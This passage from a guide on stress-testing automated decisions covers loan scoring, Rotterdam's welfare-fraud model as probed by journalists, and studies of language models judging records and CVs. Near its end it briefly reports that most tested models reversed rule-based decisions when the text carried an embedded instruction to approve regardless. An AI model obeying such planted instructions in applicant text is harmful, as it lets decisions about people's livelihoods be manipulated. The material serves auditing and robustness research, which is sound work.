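Averaging models does little to protect decisions from record errors when the models agree on how a field affects risk. An ensemble of 500 logistic regressions with weights close to the lender's would still refuse the approved applicant if a clerk entered an income €90 too low. With decision trees, averaging can replace one large step in estimated risk with many small ones, which may reduce the number of flips.

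### Sensible slopes and erratic jumps

Once the tester knows which decisions are unstable, the next task is to find out why. The procedure from Prakash and colleagues starts with the 5% or 10% of people whose scores moved most, and compares their fields with everyone else's. One way to do this is the population stability index. The tester divides a field into ranges and calculates

index = sum over all ranges of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

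where p is the share of unstable people in a range and q is the share of the others. Suppose the lender uses its two-split tree, and 60% of the unstable applicants have been in their jobs for 22 to 26 months, compared with 10% of the rest. With two ranges, inside and outside that period, the index is 1.3. A field that splits 55 to 45 among unstable people and 50 to 50 among the others has an index of only 0.01. The job field is clearly the place to look.

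If a range contains nobody from one of the groups, the index becomes infinite. This happened to Prakash and colleagues with a repayment code that none of the unstable customers and only about 0.02% of the others had. Merging rare values with their neighbours avoids the problem. Instead of using the index, the tester can fit a small decision tree that predicts each person's score change from their fields, and see where it splits.

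Both methods can point to the wrong field if two fields usually rise and fall together. The tester should therefore change one suspect field at a time, keep the others fixed, and plot the score against that field's value. A partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average prediction at each value of a field, helps show whether the pattern holds across people.

A score that rises or falls steadily as a field changes suggests sensitivity, meaning the model responds to a field that affects risk, while a score that rises, falls and rises again over a narrow range suggests instability. Prakash and colleagues count these changes of direction and treat a volatile record as a case of sensitivity if its score never changes direction. By this test, the approved applicant's flip under the lender's formula is a case of sensitivity, because the estimated risk falls steadily as income rises.

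The count cannot detect every spurious jump. The default risk predicted by the lender's tree drops from 0.26 to 0.14 at 24 months in the job and never changes direction, so the tree would pass. The tester also has to check how often past borrowers defaulted. Suppose the lender has 1,000 borrowers with 18 to 23 months in the job and 1,000 with 24 to 29 months, and their records are otherwise similar. If 26% of the first group and 14% of the second defaulted, the step reflects a real difference, though risk may change more gradually than the tree implies. If 15% of both groups defaulted, the step is an accident of training. With groups this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three percentage points.

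### Faults in the test itself

A surprising flip rate may come from the test and not from the model. These faults are common, and each has a recognisable sign:

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Rounding cancels every change to a whole-number field | All copies have the original value, and the field never causes a flip |
| The budget is too large | Copies differ from the original as much as two unrelated applicants do |
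| Software pulls extreme values back into range | Many copies have exactly the highest or lowest value in the data |
| The test changes income but not the debt ratio | The ratio in a copy does not equal debt payments divided by income |
| The test compares new decisions with repayments, not with the original decisions | Flips appear even when the budget is zero |
| Software recalculates medians or scales from the altered batch | Unaltered records get new scores when other records in the batch change |
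| The script drops copies that the system rejects | There are fewer results than people multiplied by copies |

Two quick trial runs catch several of these faults. With a budget of zero, the flip rate should equal the baseline. With a very large change, such as an extra €10,000 a month for everyone, the lender's formula should approve nearly all applicants. If it doesn't, the altered values are probably not reaching the model, and a low flip rate in the real test would not be evidence that the decisions are stable.

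## Testing a welfare system from outside: Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its 30,000 or so welfare recipients to investigate. In 2023, the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an experiment on the model's last version. They had obtained the model, so they could change people's records and see how that affected the scores. They changed fields such as sex and age to look for discrimination, but much of their method would also suit a test of small errors.

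The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The model combined 315 fields into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a person was breaking the rules. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), WIRED's account republished by the Pulitzer Center, says the fields included the length of a person's last relationship, the number of emails they had sent the city, and 54 fields based on caseworkers' opinions. The model consisted of 500 boosted decision trees with up to nine questions each, so its scores changed in steps.

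The city ranked recipients by score and referred roughly the top 10% for investigation. In practice it investigated 1,000 to 1,500 people in a typical year and could skip people it had investigated recently. Investigators might check bank statements or visit homes, and some people lost benefits or had to repay large sums because of small errors. In this system, a flip is a move into or out of the top 10%.

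### How the journalists got the model and the data

The journalists made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. It also shared the list of fields, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* explains that these materials allowed only a partial audit. The city released the model file later, when it faced possible court action.

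The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each field instead. The web page with the charts also contained the underlying records of 12,707 people, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. They kept it under restricted access for the analysis, arguing that the investigation was in the public interest. Without those records, they could have scored invented people but could not have measured how many real people a change would affect.

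### Setting one field to the same value for everyone

If women have higher scores than men, the model may be responding to sex itself or to something that differs between the women and men in the data, such as age. Lighthouse Reports therefore used two tests. The first was demographic parity, under the name statistical parity. The second, controlled statistical parity, requires equal rates among people whose other fields, C, have the same values, c:

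P(flagged | woman, C = c) = P(flagged | man, C = c)

The data contain few men and women who match on more than 300 other fields, so the journalists created the matches themselves:

1. They made two copies of the whole dataset.
2. They set sex to "man" for everyone in one copy and "woman" for everyone in the other.
3. They ran the model on both copies.
4. They compared each person's two scores, and the share of each copy above the threshold that cut off the top 10% of the original records.

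Keeping the threshold fixed makes sense here because it shows what would happen to one person if their record changed and everyone else's stayed the same.

For fields with more than two values, the journalists made one copy for each value. When a field had too many values for this, they chose a few, such as 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days for the time at the current address. They also found more than 130 rules linking fields by reading the city's code and examining the data. For instance, a record marked "parent" must have at least one child, so they changed both fields together.

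The journalists repeated the tests on synthetic people to check that the results did not depend on reusing the training records. They generated these people with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that approximates each field's distribution and the correlations between fields, and discarded 137 records that broke a rule before testing. The results were mostly similar.

### Raw gaps and the effect of one field

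The table separates the differences between groups in the real data from the effects of changing the fields.

| Characteristic | Difference between groups as they are | Effect of changing the field or fields |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Scores fall with age | Average score ranges from 0.45 to 0.559 |
| Sex | Women's average score is 0.01 higher | Women's average score is almost 0.02 higher, and they are 1.25 times as likely to exceed the threshold |
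| Parenthood | Parents' share of high scorers is almost 1.7 times their share of the data | With one child each, people exceed the threshold 1.09 times as often as the 10% norm |
| Dutch language requirement | People who have not passed are almost twice as likely to exceed the threshold | They are over 1.5 times as likely as people who passed 720 days ago |
| All Dutch proficiency fields together | No single figure | Poor Dutch makes people 2.22 times as likely to exceed the threshold as strong Dutch |

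Most of the gap for parents disappears when only parenthood changes, so the gap comes largely from other things parents have in common, such as having been in a relationship. When only sex changes, the gap in average scores nearly doubles, so women's other characteristics were partly offsetting the effect of being a woman. Before any change, men among the synthetic people were slightly more likely than women to exceed the threshold, but being a woman still raised the score when nothing else differed.

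The results for sex also show why comparing totals is not enough. The share of people above the threshold fell from the usual 10% to 9.0% with everyone set to "man", and rose to 11.3% with everyone set to "woman". The difference between the two settings is about 290 of the 12,707 people, so changing the recorded sex flips at least 2.3% of decisions. The true flip rate could be as high as 20.3%, because the model might flag some people only as women and others only as men. Tree-based models can do this because they can apply different rules to men and women. Counting the flips person by person would give the true rate.

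### Combined profiles

Nobody can test every combination of 315 fields, so the journalists built profiles from characteristics that had individually raised scores and from interviews with people the city had investigated. They then made a copy of the dataset for each combination of values in a profile.

One profile, "Sara", is a single mother of two with financial difficulties. Mothers with such difficulties were almost three times as likely to exceed the threshold as men with the opposite characteristics. "Yusef" is an Arabic-speaking migrant with poor Dutch who shares a flat in a district where most residents have a migrant background. When everyone in the dataset had his characteristics, more than 16% exceeded the threshold. When everyone was a migrant mother, more than 26% did, over five times as many as when everyone was a single Dutch man.

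That 26% depends heavily on the threshold. The people in the training data had higher scores than welfare recipients in general, so a threshold based on them was too high. Nearly 50% of the migrant mothers would exceed an estimate of the real threshold with the same scores.

WIRED also showed how a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam would move up the city's list if his details were changed step by step to match Sara's. A rank above 27,000 put a person at risk of investigation. The journalists did not have the real list, so they simulated 30,000 scores from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation the city gave them. The ranks can therefore be converted back into approximate changes in score.

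| Change | Places moved | New rank | Rise in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 16,815 | |
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 | 0.41 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 | 0.22 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 | 0.45 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 | 0.48 |

The last change raises Sara's score the most but moves her the fewest places, because fewer people have scores that high. The number of places moved is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the model responds to a field. The order of the changes may also matter, since the effect of one field in a decision tree can depend on the others.

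Before the last change, Sara is 242 places below the cut-off for investigation, while the typical man is more than 10,000 places below it. A minor error in her record could plausibly put her over the cut-off.

### Unexplained zeros, missing comments and 52 young people

The field for spoken language had codes for 265 languages, but half the people in the data had the code 0. The city told the journalists that it did not know what this meant. People with a 0 were over-represented among the high scorers. If 0 means that nobody recorded the language, half the records contain a hidden blank that may affect the score. A tester could check this by changing the code to 0 for people whose language is known and counting how many decisions change.

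A search for blanks would probably miss the problem, because the language field contains a number like any other. In a mathematics thesis, *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, Versluis (2025) checked 12,645 of the synthetic records and found no values marked as missing.

Caseworkers' comments had a similar problem. The system stored any comment as 1 and an empty comment field as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments about things like their attitude. For the Yusef profile, removing these comments raised the score slightly and increased the share above the threshold from 15.44% to more than 16%. This part of the experiment comes closest to testing record errors, because a busy caseworker could easily leave a comment out. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model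 used their comments.

The training data also contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative training set of the same size would have had about 880. If half of the 52 had broken the rules, the true rate for young people could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%, even if the city had chosen them at random. But the city did not choose everyone at random. Some investigations began with a tip or targeted a group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

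Age was the most important field in the city's own evaluation, with almost three times the influence of the next. WIRED concluded that the model rated young people as higher risk based on a sample too small to be useful. That is a fair criticism of the scores for people under 27. But 99.6% of the training records belonged to people aged 27 or over, so most of the field's importance must come from differences among them. The shortage of young people does not show that those differences are false.

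### What large changes can show about small errors

The experiment gives strong evidence that the model responded to sex, age and language skills. It gives much less evidence about whether a small error would change a decision, because most of the changes it tested were far larger than a typical error.

The tests varied age in steps of ten years, so they cannot show how the score changes within each step. Suppose the score is 0.03 lower at age 50 than at 40. It could fall evenly between those ages, so that a one-year error in someone's age changes it by 0.003, or it could fall all at once at a single split at 45, so that a one-year error across that split changes it by 0.03.

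A model could also pass the attribute-swap test and still be unstable. If it did not use sex at all, changing everyone's recorded sex would change no decisions, but a wrong date in the address field could still lead to someone being investigated.

### The investigators' limits and the city's reply

The city did not say which people in the training data had broken the rules, so Lighthouse Reports could not tell whether the groups with higher scores had more violations or whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with around 21% of recipients the city chose at random. Some altered records were implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The city retrained the model every year, so earlier versions may have behaved differently. About 70% of the fields were the same in 2017–2018 and 2020–2021.

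Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It agreed that the language fields were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, and said it had changed the selection of fields four times before suspending the model. In 2021, *gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had already warned that fields such as low literacy could bias the results.

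The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, states that the model only selected people for an interview and that an employee decided whether their benefits were lawful. This limits the harm of a flip, but an investigation is a burden even for someone who has done nothing wrong. The entry also states that the algorithm did not process age, which contradicts the journalists' analysis of the model file.

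Assessments of how well the model worked differ. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the city's performance chart for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". But Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) states that investigations based on the model between 2018 and 2021 led to a stopped benefit or a demand for repayment more often than random checks did. An internal evaluation found that the model performed 50% better than random selection. If random checks find violations in 21% of cases, checks based on the model would find them in about 32%, so roughly two thirds of the people selected would still have done nothing wrong.

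The same document describes plans for a replacement model, trained only on data about people the city had chosen at random. The people it selected had to match the welfare population in characteristics such as sex, and it had to be at least 1% better than random selection at finding violations. A model could meet both standards and still select different people because of a mistyped date. The city later abandoned the replacement because it could not rule out bias linked to nationality or origin.

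### A test of small errors on the same model

A stability test of this model would first measure how often the result changes for the same input. This baseline flip rate may not be zero. The research institute TNO examined a program for detecting welfare fraud in the municipality of Nissewaard and found that it gave different results for the same input, according to a government answer published by the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

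The tester would then need an error model, based on checking the city's files against letters, leases and appointment logs. Likely errors include a move recorded a month late, a former roommate still on file, an appointment counted twice, a missing comment and a language code of 0 for someone whose language is known.

The tester should make these changes in the two databases that supplied the model's data, one for benefits and one for job-seeking support, and then run the city's own preparation code. The remaining steps would be the same as for the lender, and the tester would separately count the people who move into the top 10% and those who move out. For a software fault that affects everyone, the tester would rank the whole list again.

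The model file also makes a worst-case search practical. The 500 trees contain at most 4,500 splits, an average of about 14 per field. If every field is a number, testing one value from each interval between split points covers every possible change to any single field. This requires at most 4,815 scores per person, or about 61 million for everyone in the training data. If no allowed value of a field flips a person's decision, the search proves that an error in that field alone cannot change it. Linked fields, such as parenthood and the number of children, would require testing extra combinations of values.

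The journalists could have run much of this search with the files they had. To find out how often real errors change decisions, they would also have needed the city's original database entries and evidence about its mistakes.

### What access an outside tester needs

| What the tester has | What the tester can measure |
|---|---|
| Documents and code | Which fields the system uses and how it prepares them |
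| A way to score altered records | Flips for invented or volunteered records |
| The above, plus a representative set of real records | Flip rates for chosen changes |
| The above, plus original database entries and working preparation code | The effect of errors made before the system computes its fields |
| The above, plus an audit of record errors | How often real errors are likely to flip decisions |
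| The above, plus the results of investigations | Whether the flips make decisions better or worse |

Rotterdam refused to release the results of investigations, but a stability test does not need them.

Anyone can explore the Rotterdam model's scores in real time on the website *Rotterdam Risk Scores*. They can use it to look for a flip in one invented record, but not to estimate a flip rate for the city.

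The public synthetic records allow larger experiments. Versluis used them to train new models and found that the choice of fields had a large effect. In the version closest to the original, people with one combined high-risk profile exceeded their expected share of the top 10% by 6.6 percentage points. In a version with 156 fields, the excess was 14.3 points. But Versluis did not have the city's records of who had broken the rules, so these are not the models the city would have built. Synthetic records also reproduce the links between fields imperfectly, so their distances from the split points may differ from those of real records.

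Lighthouse Reports later tested Amsterdam's welfare model without receiving personal data. The journalists designed the tests, and city staff ran them on the real records and returned only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

The same arrangement could work for a stability test. The tester would send a script that alters the records, scores them and returns only the number of flips for each type of error and each group. To check that the city had run it correctly, the tester could include a set of synthetic records, score them separately with a copy of the model and compare the results. An independent auditor would still have to confirm on site that the city had used the correct real records, because the synthetic ones would not prove that.

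## Testing language models that read applicant records

A language model takes text as input, so an organisation must write out a person's record before the model can assess them. There are many ways to do this, and the choice can change the decision even if every value stays the same. The lender's formula does not have this problem, because it multiplies each field by its own weight wherever the field appears in the record.

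### From a record to a text

The approved applicant's record could reach a language model in any of these forms:

| Format | Text |
|---|---|
| Array | Income, debt ratio, months in job, late payments: [2500, 20, 24, 0] |
| Sentences | The income is 2500. The debt ratio is 20. The months in job are 24. The late payments are 0. |
| JSON, a format for exchanging data | {"income": 2500, "debt_ratio": 20, "months_in_job": 24, "late_payments": 0} |
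| Prose | The applicant earns €2,500 a month, spends 20% of it on debts, has had the same job for two years and has never paid late. |

Four fields can go in 24 orders, and ten fields in more than 3.6 million. The lender could also reword or rearrange the instructions and the list of possible answers in the request.

In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States to ten open models in several formats. Some formats close to ordinary sentences gave higher F1 scores but wider gaps between men and women, so a lender that picks a format for its accuracy could make its decisions less fair. The study reports averages, so it does not show how many applicants would have received a different decision in another format.

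Part of the reason is how these models process text. They split it into short pieces, called tokens, and calculate how much weight to give each one, a process called attention. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) measured attention in a small Llama model as it predicted numbers from example records. The model gave more attention to fields near the beginning or end of an example than to those in the middle, so moving a field can change its influence on the prediction.

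### Keeping every value the same

A rewriting test changes the text of a request but keeps the facts the same. The tester sends the original request, then sends it again unchanged to measure the baseline flip rate. The tester then sends rewritten versions, each with one change: the order of the fields, the format, the names or order of the possible answers, or the wording of the instructions. A short program can make most of these changes, and the tester can check them by converting each rewrite back and comparing the result with the original.

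Free text is harder to check. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, such as those of older or less educated writers, and told them to keep every fact. Two other models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One flagged 3.3% of the sampled rewrites for a change that could affect the outcome, and the other flagged 11.7%.

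Three systems decided whether each complaint deserved money, another remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, and decisions still differed among rewrites that neither checker had flagged. The average gaps between groups of writers were at most half a percentage point. Putting every complaint into one standard style nearly removed the education gap for one system, but did not make individual decisions more stable.

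### Seven models and 21 rewrites

The largest test of rewriting tabular records is an October 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. They compared three ordinary language models with four typed decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. They tested the models on 3,481 records from ten datasets and on two other tasks, checking claims about tables and finding unusual records. They used 21 types of rewrite across the three tasks.

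The table shows the percentage of the 3,481 records on which the model's decision differed from its original one. The last column counts records whose decision changed under at least one of six new layouts, two with new field orders and four with new formats.

| Model | Identical request | Answers reversed | Fields reversed | JSON | Any of six layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4.7 | 5.9 | 17.5 | 14.7 | 33.8 |
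| Clef | 1.6 | 1.6 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 31.7 |
| Kev-27B | 0.6 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0 | 22.7 | 19.9 | 17.6 | 39.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3 | 13.7 | 23.1 | 17.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1 | 13.6 | 15.2 | 17.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4 | 26.8 | 15.1 | 17.5 | 35.5 |

The first four are the decision models. Jev, Clef and Kev-27B were much less sensitive than most of the others to the order of the answers (Clef's software sorts them, so reversing them has no effect). No model was stable when the layout of the record changed.

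GPT-6 Luna Decisions always gave the same answer to an identical request, but reversing the order of the answer options changed 22.7% of its decisions. Across the three tasks, at least 92% of these changes were to the option now listed first. A lender using a model like this could refuse some applicants just because "refuse" was listed before "approve". Consistent answers to identical requests are therefore no evidence that a model's decisions will stay the same when a request is rewritten.

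The last column needs some care, because a decision that has six chances to change will sometimes do so at random. If a model changes a share p of its decisions when it receives the same request twice, then k independent attempts would change at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

With six attempts, this gives about 4% for Kev-27B, far below the observed 32.2%. For Jev it gives 25%, so randomness could explain much of the observed 33.8%. For GPT-6 Luna it gives 57%, more than the observed 42.8%, so the last column does not show that layout matters for that model. These are upper limits, since random flips tend to affect the same borderline records repeatedly.

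Overall performance changed much less than individual decisions. Shuffling the fields changed 15.9% of Jev's decisions but lowered its macro-F1, the average F1 across the possible outcomes, only from 52.1 to 51.6 out of 100. Some format changes had a larger effect, such as replacing the array of numbers with JSON, which raised Qwen's macro-F1 from 52.2 to 59.6.

The decision about a person can also depend on their place in a batch. The decision models received 16 records per request, and shuffling the questions about those records changed 14.9% of Clef's decisions but almost none of Kev-27B's. A tester should therefore use the same batch size as the live system and vary each person's position.

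The ten datasets include income and credit data, but Zhang and colleagues report the flips for each rewrite only for all ten combined, so their figures are not flip rates for loan applicants. They also did not test renamed fields or converted units, such as €30,000 a year instead of €2,500 a month.

### How far confidence predicts a flip

The researchers measured each decision model's confidence as the probability of its chosen answer. Of the least confident quarter of Jev's decisions, 78% changed under at least one of the six layouts, compared with 0.9% of the most confident quarter. The other three decision models showed a similar pattern. These results are consistent with the lender's margin formula, in which a small shift reverses only decisions that are already close.

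Ordinary language models do not return a ready-made probability for each decision, so the researchers measured confidence by asking each model the same question ten times and counting how often it repeated its original answer. This worked well for Qwen, which changed 2.6% of the decisions in its most confident quarter, but poorly for Llama, which changed 26.8%. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number was usually worse. By that measure, Qwen changed 23.4% of the decisions in its most confident quarter.

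A lender could use low confidence to choose which applications to check again, but could not rely on high confidence to find correct decisions. Of all Jev's decisions, 23% were wrong and stayed the same under every layout. Their average confidence was 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 for correct decisions that also stayed the same.

### Scoring the same CVs seven times

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues tested how stable an employer's shortlist is, using 572 real CVs from 11 occupations. Four models scored each CV from 0 to 100 against a job description, in seven identical runs. A score of 50 or more meant "fit", and the five highest-scoring CVs in each occupation formed the shortlist.

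| Model | "Fit" labels that changed between runs | Shortlisted CVs that dropped out in an average run | Shortlisted CVs that dropped out after one added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0% | 0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |
| Jev | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0% to 8.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |

The added line gave the candidate's name, gender, ethnicity or region of origin. With "Gender: Female" added, 37% of GPT-6 Luna's shortlist dropped out. The figure was also 37% with "Gender: Male", and nearly 30% with no change. An auditor who saw only a single run with "Gender: Female" might suspect discrimination.

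Laya always gave the same score to the same CV, yet adding one line could remove almost a quarter of its shortlist. It was also barely better than chance at identifying suitable candidates in a second dataset, with an AUC of 0.52. The other three were not much better, at 0.63 to 0.65.

Ul Haq and colleagues recalculated the label flips at every whole-number cut-off from 5 to 95 to see how much the results depended on the cut-off of 50. GPT-6 Luna had the most flips at every cut-off, peaking at 6.0%. Jev had fewer than the two GPT models at every cut-off from 22 to 73. Flips were most common where many CVs had similar scores, as with the lender's applicants near its threshold. Shortlists changed more than labels partly because the GPT models used coarser scales, which produced more ties for fifth place.

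### Hardship stories and written rules

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) found much greater stability when it tested whether emotional details affect decisions that follow explicit rules. Chun and Elkins wrote nine cases about loans, hospital triage and student appeals, and gave them to eight models. In one case, the rules require a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version of the case adds a vivid story of hardship, and another adds a neutral passage of similar length on a subject such as a botanical garden.

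The stories lowered the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 2.9% of 6,734 matched pairs had different decisions, and the changes went in both directions about equally often. The models still reacted to relevant facts. In the financial and medical cases, they responded correctly 97% to 100% of the time to changes that should alter the decision, such as raising a credit score from 672 to 700, which should lead to approval. They did much worse in two of the student appeals, which required a judgement about documents.

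These results are compatible with the row-classification study, because the tasks were different. Zhang and colleagues asked models to judge records without giving them a formula, so many decisions were close calls. Chun and Elkins supplied the rule, and each case had one clear answer. They also kept the rule's wording fixed, which may matter a great deal. In *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, restating the same policy rule changed the strongest model's accuracy by 24 percentage points. A welfare office that gives a model its eligibility rules should therefore test several wordings of the rules, as well as different accounts of the applicant's situation.

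Even in these otherwise stable cases, seven of the eight models reversed decisions when the text contained a direct instruction to approve regardless.

### Missing facts in unemployment claims

A language model can also decide without a fact it needs. Software that fills a blank with the median follows a rule that a tester can inspect, but a language model's answer may depend on an unstated assumption. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado, where the labour department has piloted AI tools to help its staff. In 56% of them, the researchers withheld one to four essential facts, so the right response was to ask for more information.

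On average, four AI systems recognised that facts were missing in only 15% of the incomplete cases. GPT-5.2 did best, at 30%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8%. Sonnet declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. All four systems were 84% to 90% accurate when the facts were complete, so a test that used only complete records would have missed the problem. Newer models may do better.

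Telling the models to withhold a decision when information was missing helped, but it could make them too cautious. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on complete ones. A more structured method avoided most of this trade-off. Sonnet had to list the legal requirements, check each one against the facts, and review the result before deciding, and its accuracy reached 89% on both kinds of case.

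A tester could make two versions of the approved applicant's record, one without the line about months in the job and one where that line reads "months in job: unknown". The lender's formula approves this person only with at least 18 months in the job. If the lender wants the model to follow the same policy, the model's output should be a request for the missing value. An immediate approval or refusal would mean that the decision relied on an assumed value.

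### Models trained on the table

A classifier trained on a table has a fixed place for each field, so reordering the text on a screen cannot affect it. Retraining on reordered columns can change the results slightly for some methods, mostly because of random choices during training. Liu and colleagues tested changes of this kind on artificial data. Renaming the fields changed the average prediction error of GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, by up to 82%, but did not affect ordinary trained models.

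Tabular foundation models come between the two. These neural networks are trained on many tables in advance and can make predictions for a new table from labelled examples. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), two such models kept 98.2% of their predictions when the columns were reordered. The language models in the October study kept only 77% to 85%, though on different data.

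The trained models were also more accurate in that study. The best had a macro-F1 of 80.0 after training on all the available examples, compared with 62.5 for the best language model given no examples. With about 64 or more labelled records, models trained on the table or tabular foundation models matched or beat the language models given the same records. Azime and colleagues likewise found that no language model given loan records as JSON outperformed a simple logistic regression. A lender with thousands of past loans therefore has little reason to give a plain table to a language model. The case for using one is stronger when the important information is in letters or other free text.

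### Why errors in the values need their own test

Tests that rewrite a record do not show how a system responds to errors in the record's values. The lender's formula would pass every rewriting test, but it refuses the approved applicant if a clerk enters an income €90 too low. A language model could likewise give the same answer in every format and still change it when one number is wrong.

Low confidence may point to people at risk from both kinds of change. However, none of these studies measures how often ordinary errors in loan records flip a language model's decisions. The closest evidence involves larger or different changes. Priest found that the three complaint systems responded 49 to 387 times as strongly to changed facts as to writing style. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, found that a confidence threshold set on clean examples could fall short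 of its stated reliability when the incoming text was noisier.

In one control in the October study, Zhang and colleagues attached field names to the values of other fields, as a clerk might by filling in the wrong boxes. This changed 12.2% of Qwen's decisions, compared with 20.4% when they shuffled the fields but kept each name with its own value. The mislabelling did more harm, lowering Qwen's macro-F1 from 52.2 to 44.1 while shuffling left it at 52.5, so comparing only the number of changed decisions would have been misleading.

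To test value errors, the tester can alter the records as for any other classifier, write each copy in exactly the format that the live system uses, and send it several times. Repeating the test in a second format shows whether the two kinds of instability interact. For the approved applicant, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Format | Income €2,500 | Income €2,410 |
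|---|---|---|
| List | 10 of 10 approve | 1 of 10 approves |
| JSON | 2 of 10 approve | 0 of 10 approve |

With the list, the income error almost always turns an approval into a refusal. With JSON, the same error makes little difference, but only because the model usually refuses the loan even when the record is correct.

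## Using the results in decisions about people's livelihoods

Once a stability test has shown which decisions are fragile, the lender can repair or replace the model, ask applicants for documents, have staff read the doubtful files, make the outcome less abrupt, or accept the risk. The choice depends on why the decisions flip and how much harm a wrong decision does.

### Matching the response to the cause

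| What the test found | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The score jumps where borrowers' risk does not | Repair or replace the model | The lender's tree refuses at 23 months in the job and approves at 24 |
| A document can settle the doubtful field | Ask for the document | A payslip confirms the income |
| Several fields are doubtful, or documents conflict | A member of staff reads the file | The payslip and the tax record disagree |
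| People with almost the same risk get opposite outcomes | Grade the outcome | The interest rate rises gradually with risk |
| Flips are rare and easy to undo | Accept the risk and write down why | Applicants can correct a mistake and get a new decision the same day |

Staff cannot make up for a spurious jump in the model by checking records. If they confirm the start date of someone with 23 months in the job, the tree still refuses the loan. The lender has to repair the model as described earlier or reject it. It helps to set the limit before the test, because a lender that sets it afterwards can always find one that its model meets. The limit might be, for example, that ordinary record errors may turn no more than 0.5% of approvals into refusals.

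Grading works best when the outcome is an amount of money, and it doesn't help an employer with one job to fill. Suppose the lender makes one-year loans of €5,000, loses half the loan when a borrower defaults, and charges everyone for their expected loss. If a clerk enters the approved applicant's income €90 too low, the estimated risk rises from 0.195 to 0.204. That adds about €23 to the price of the loan, whereas under the fixed threshold the applicant would be refused. However, every income error now changes someone's price, even for people far from the old threshold. A lender that sorts its prices into a few tiers also reintroduces thresholds.

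### A review band for the lender

The lender could send every application close to the threshold to staff. Suppose 10,000 employees apply in a year, with 4,000 applicants per unit of z around the threshold (the same density as before). Income errors affect 5% of the records and have a standard deviation, σ, of 0.08 in z, including their effect on the debt ratio. The lender should then expect about 0.8 × 0.08 × 4,000 × 5% = 12.8 wrong decisions a year from these errors.

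If the band extends a distance w on either side of the threshold, and k = w / σ, then

files to read = 2 × w × (applicants per unit of z)

share of flips inside the band = 1 − [φ(k) − k × Φ(−k)] / φ(0)

Here φ(k) is the height of the standard normal curve at k, and Φ is, as before, the share of the area under the curve that lies below a given value.

| Band, in z | Range of probabilities | Files to read | Flips in the band | Share of all flips |
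|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.04 | 0.194 to 0.206 | 320 | 6.4 | 50% |
| ±0.08 | 0.188 to 0.213 | 640 | 10.1 | 79% |
| ±0.12 | 0.181 to 0.220 | 960 | 11.8 | 93% |
| ±0.16 | 0.176 to 0.227 | 1,280 | 12.5 | 98% |

Widening the band adds files at a steady rate, but the extra files contain fewer and fewer flips. With a band of ±0.08, staff read about 63 files for each flip. Doubling the width to ±0.16 adds 640 files and 2.4 flips, or about 270 files for each additional flip.

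The band should end where the cost of checking one more file equals the harm the check is expected to prevent. Suppose each check costs €10. At the edge of the ±0.08 band, the chance that an income error has produced the wrong decision is 5% × 16%, or 0.8%, so a check is worthwhile only if a wrong decision does more than about €1,260 of harm. At the edge of the ±0.16 band, the harm would have to exceed about €8,800.

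The lender will get this calculation badly wrong if it counts only its own money. A threshold of 0.20 suits a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan, say €2,000 against €500. Its expected profit on the approved applicant is only about €13. Wrongly refusing people this close to the threshold costs the lender almost nothing, so the case for a review band rests on the harm to applicants rather than the lender's profit.

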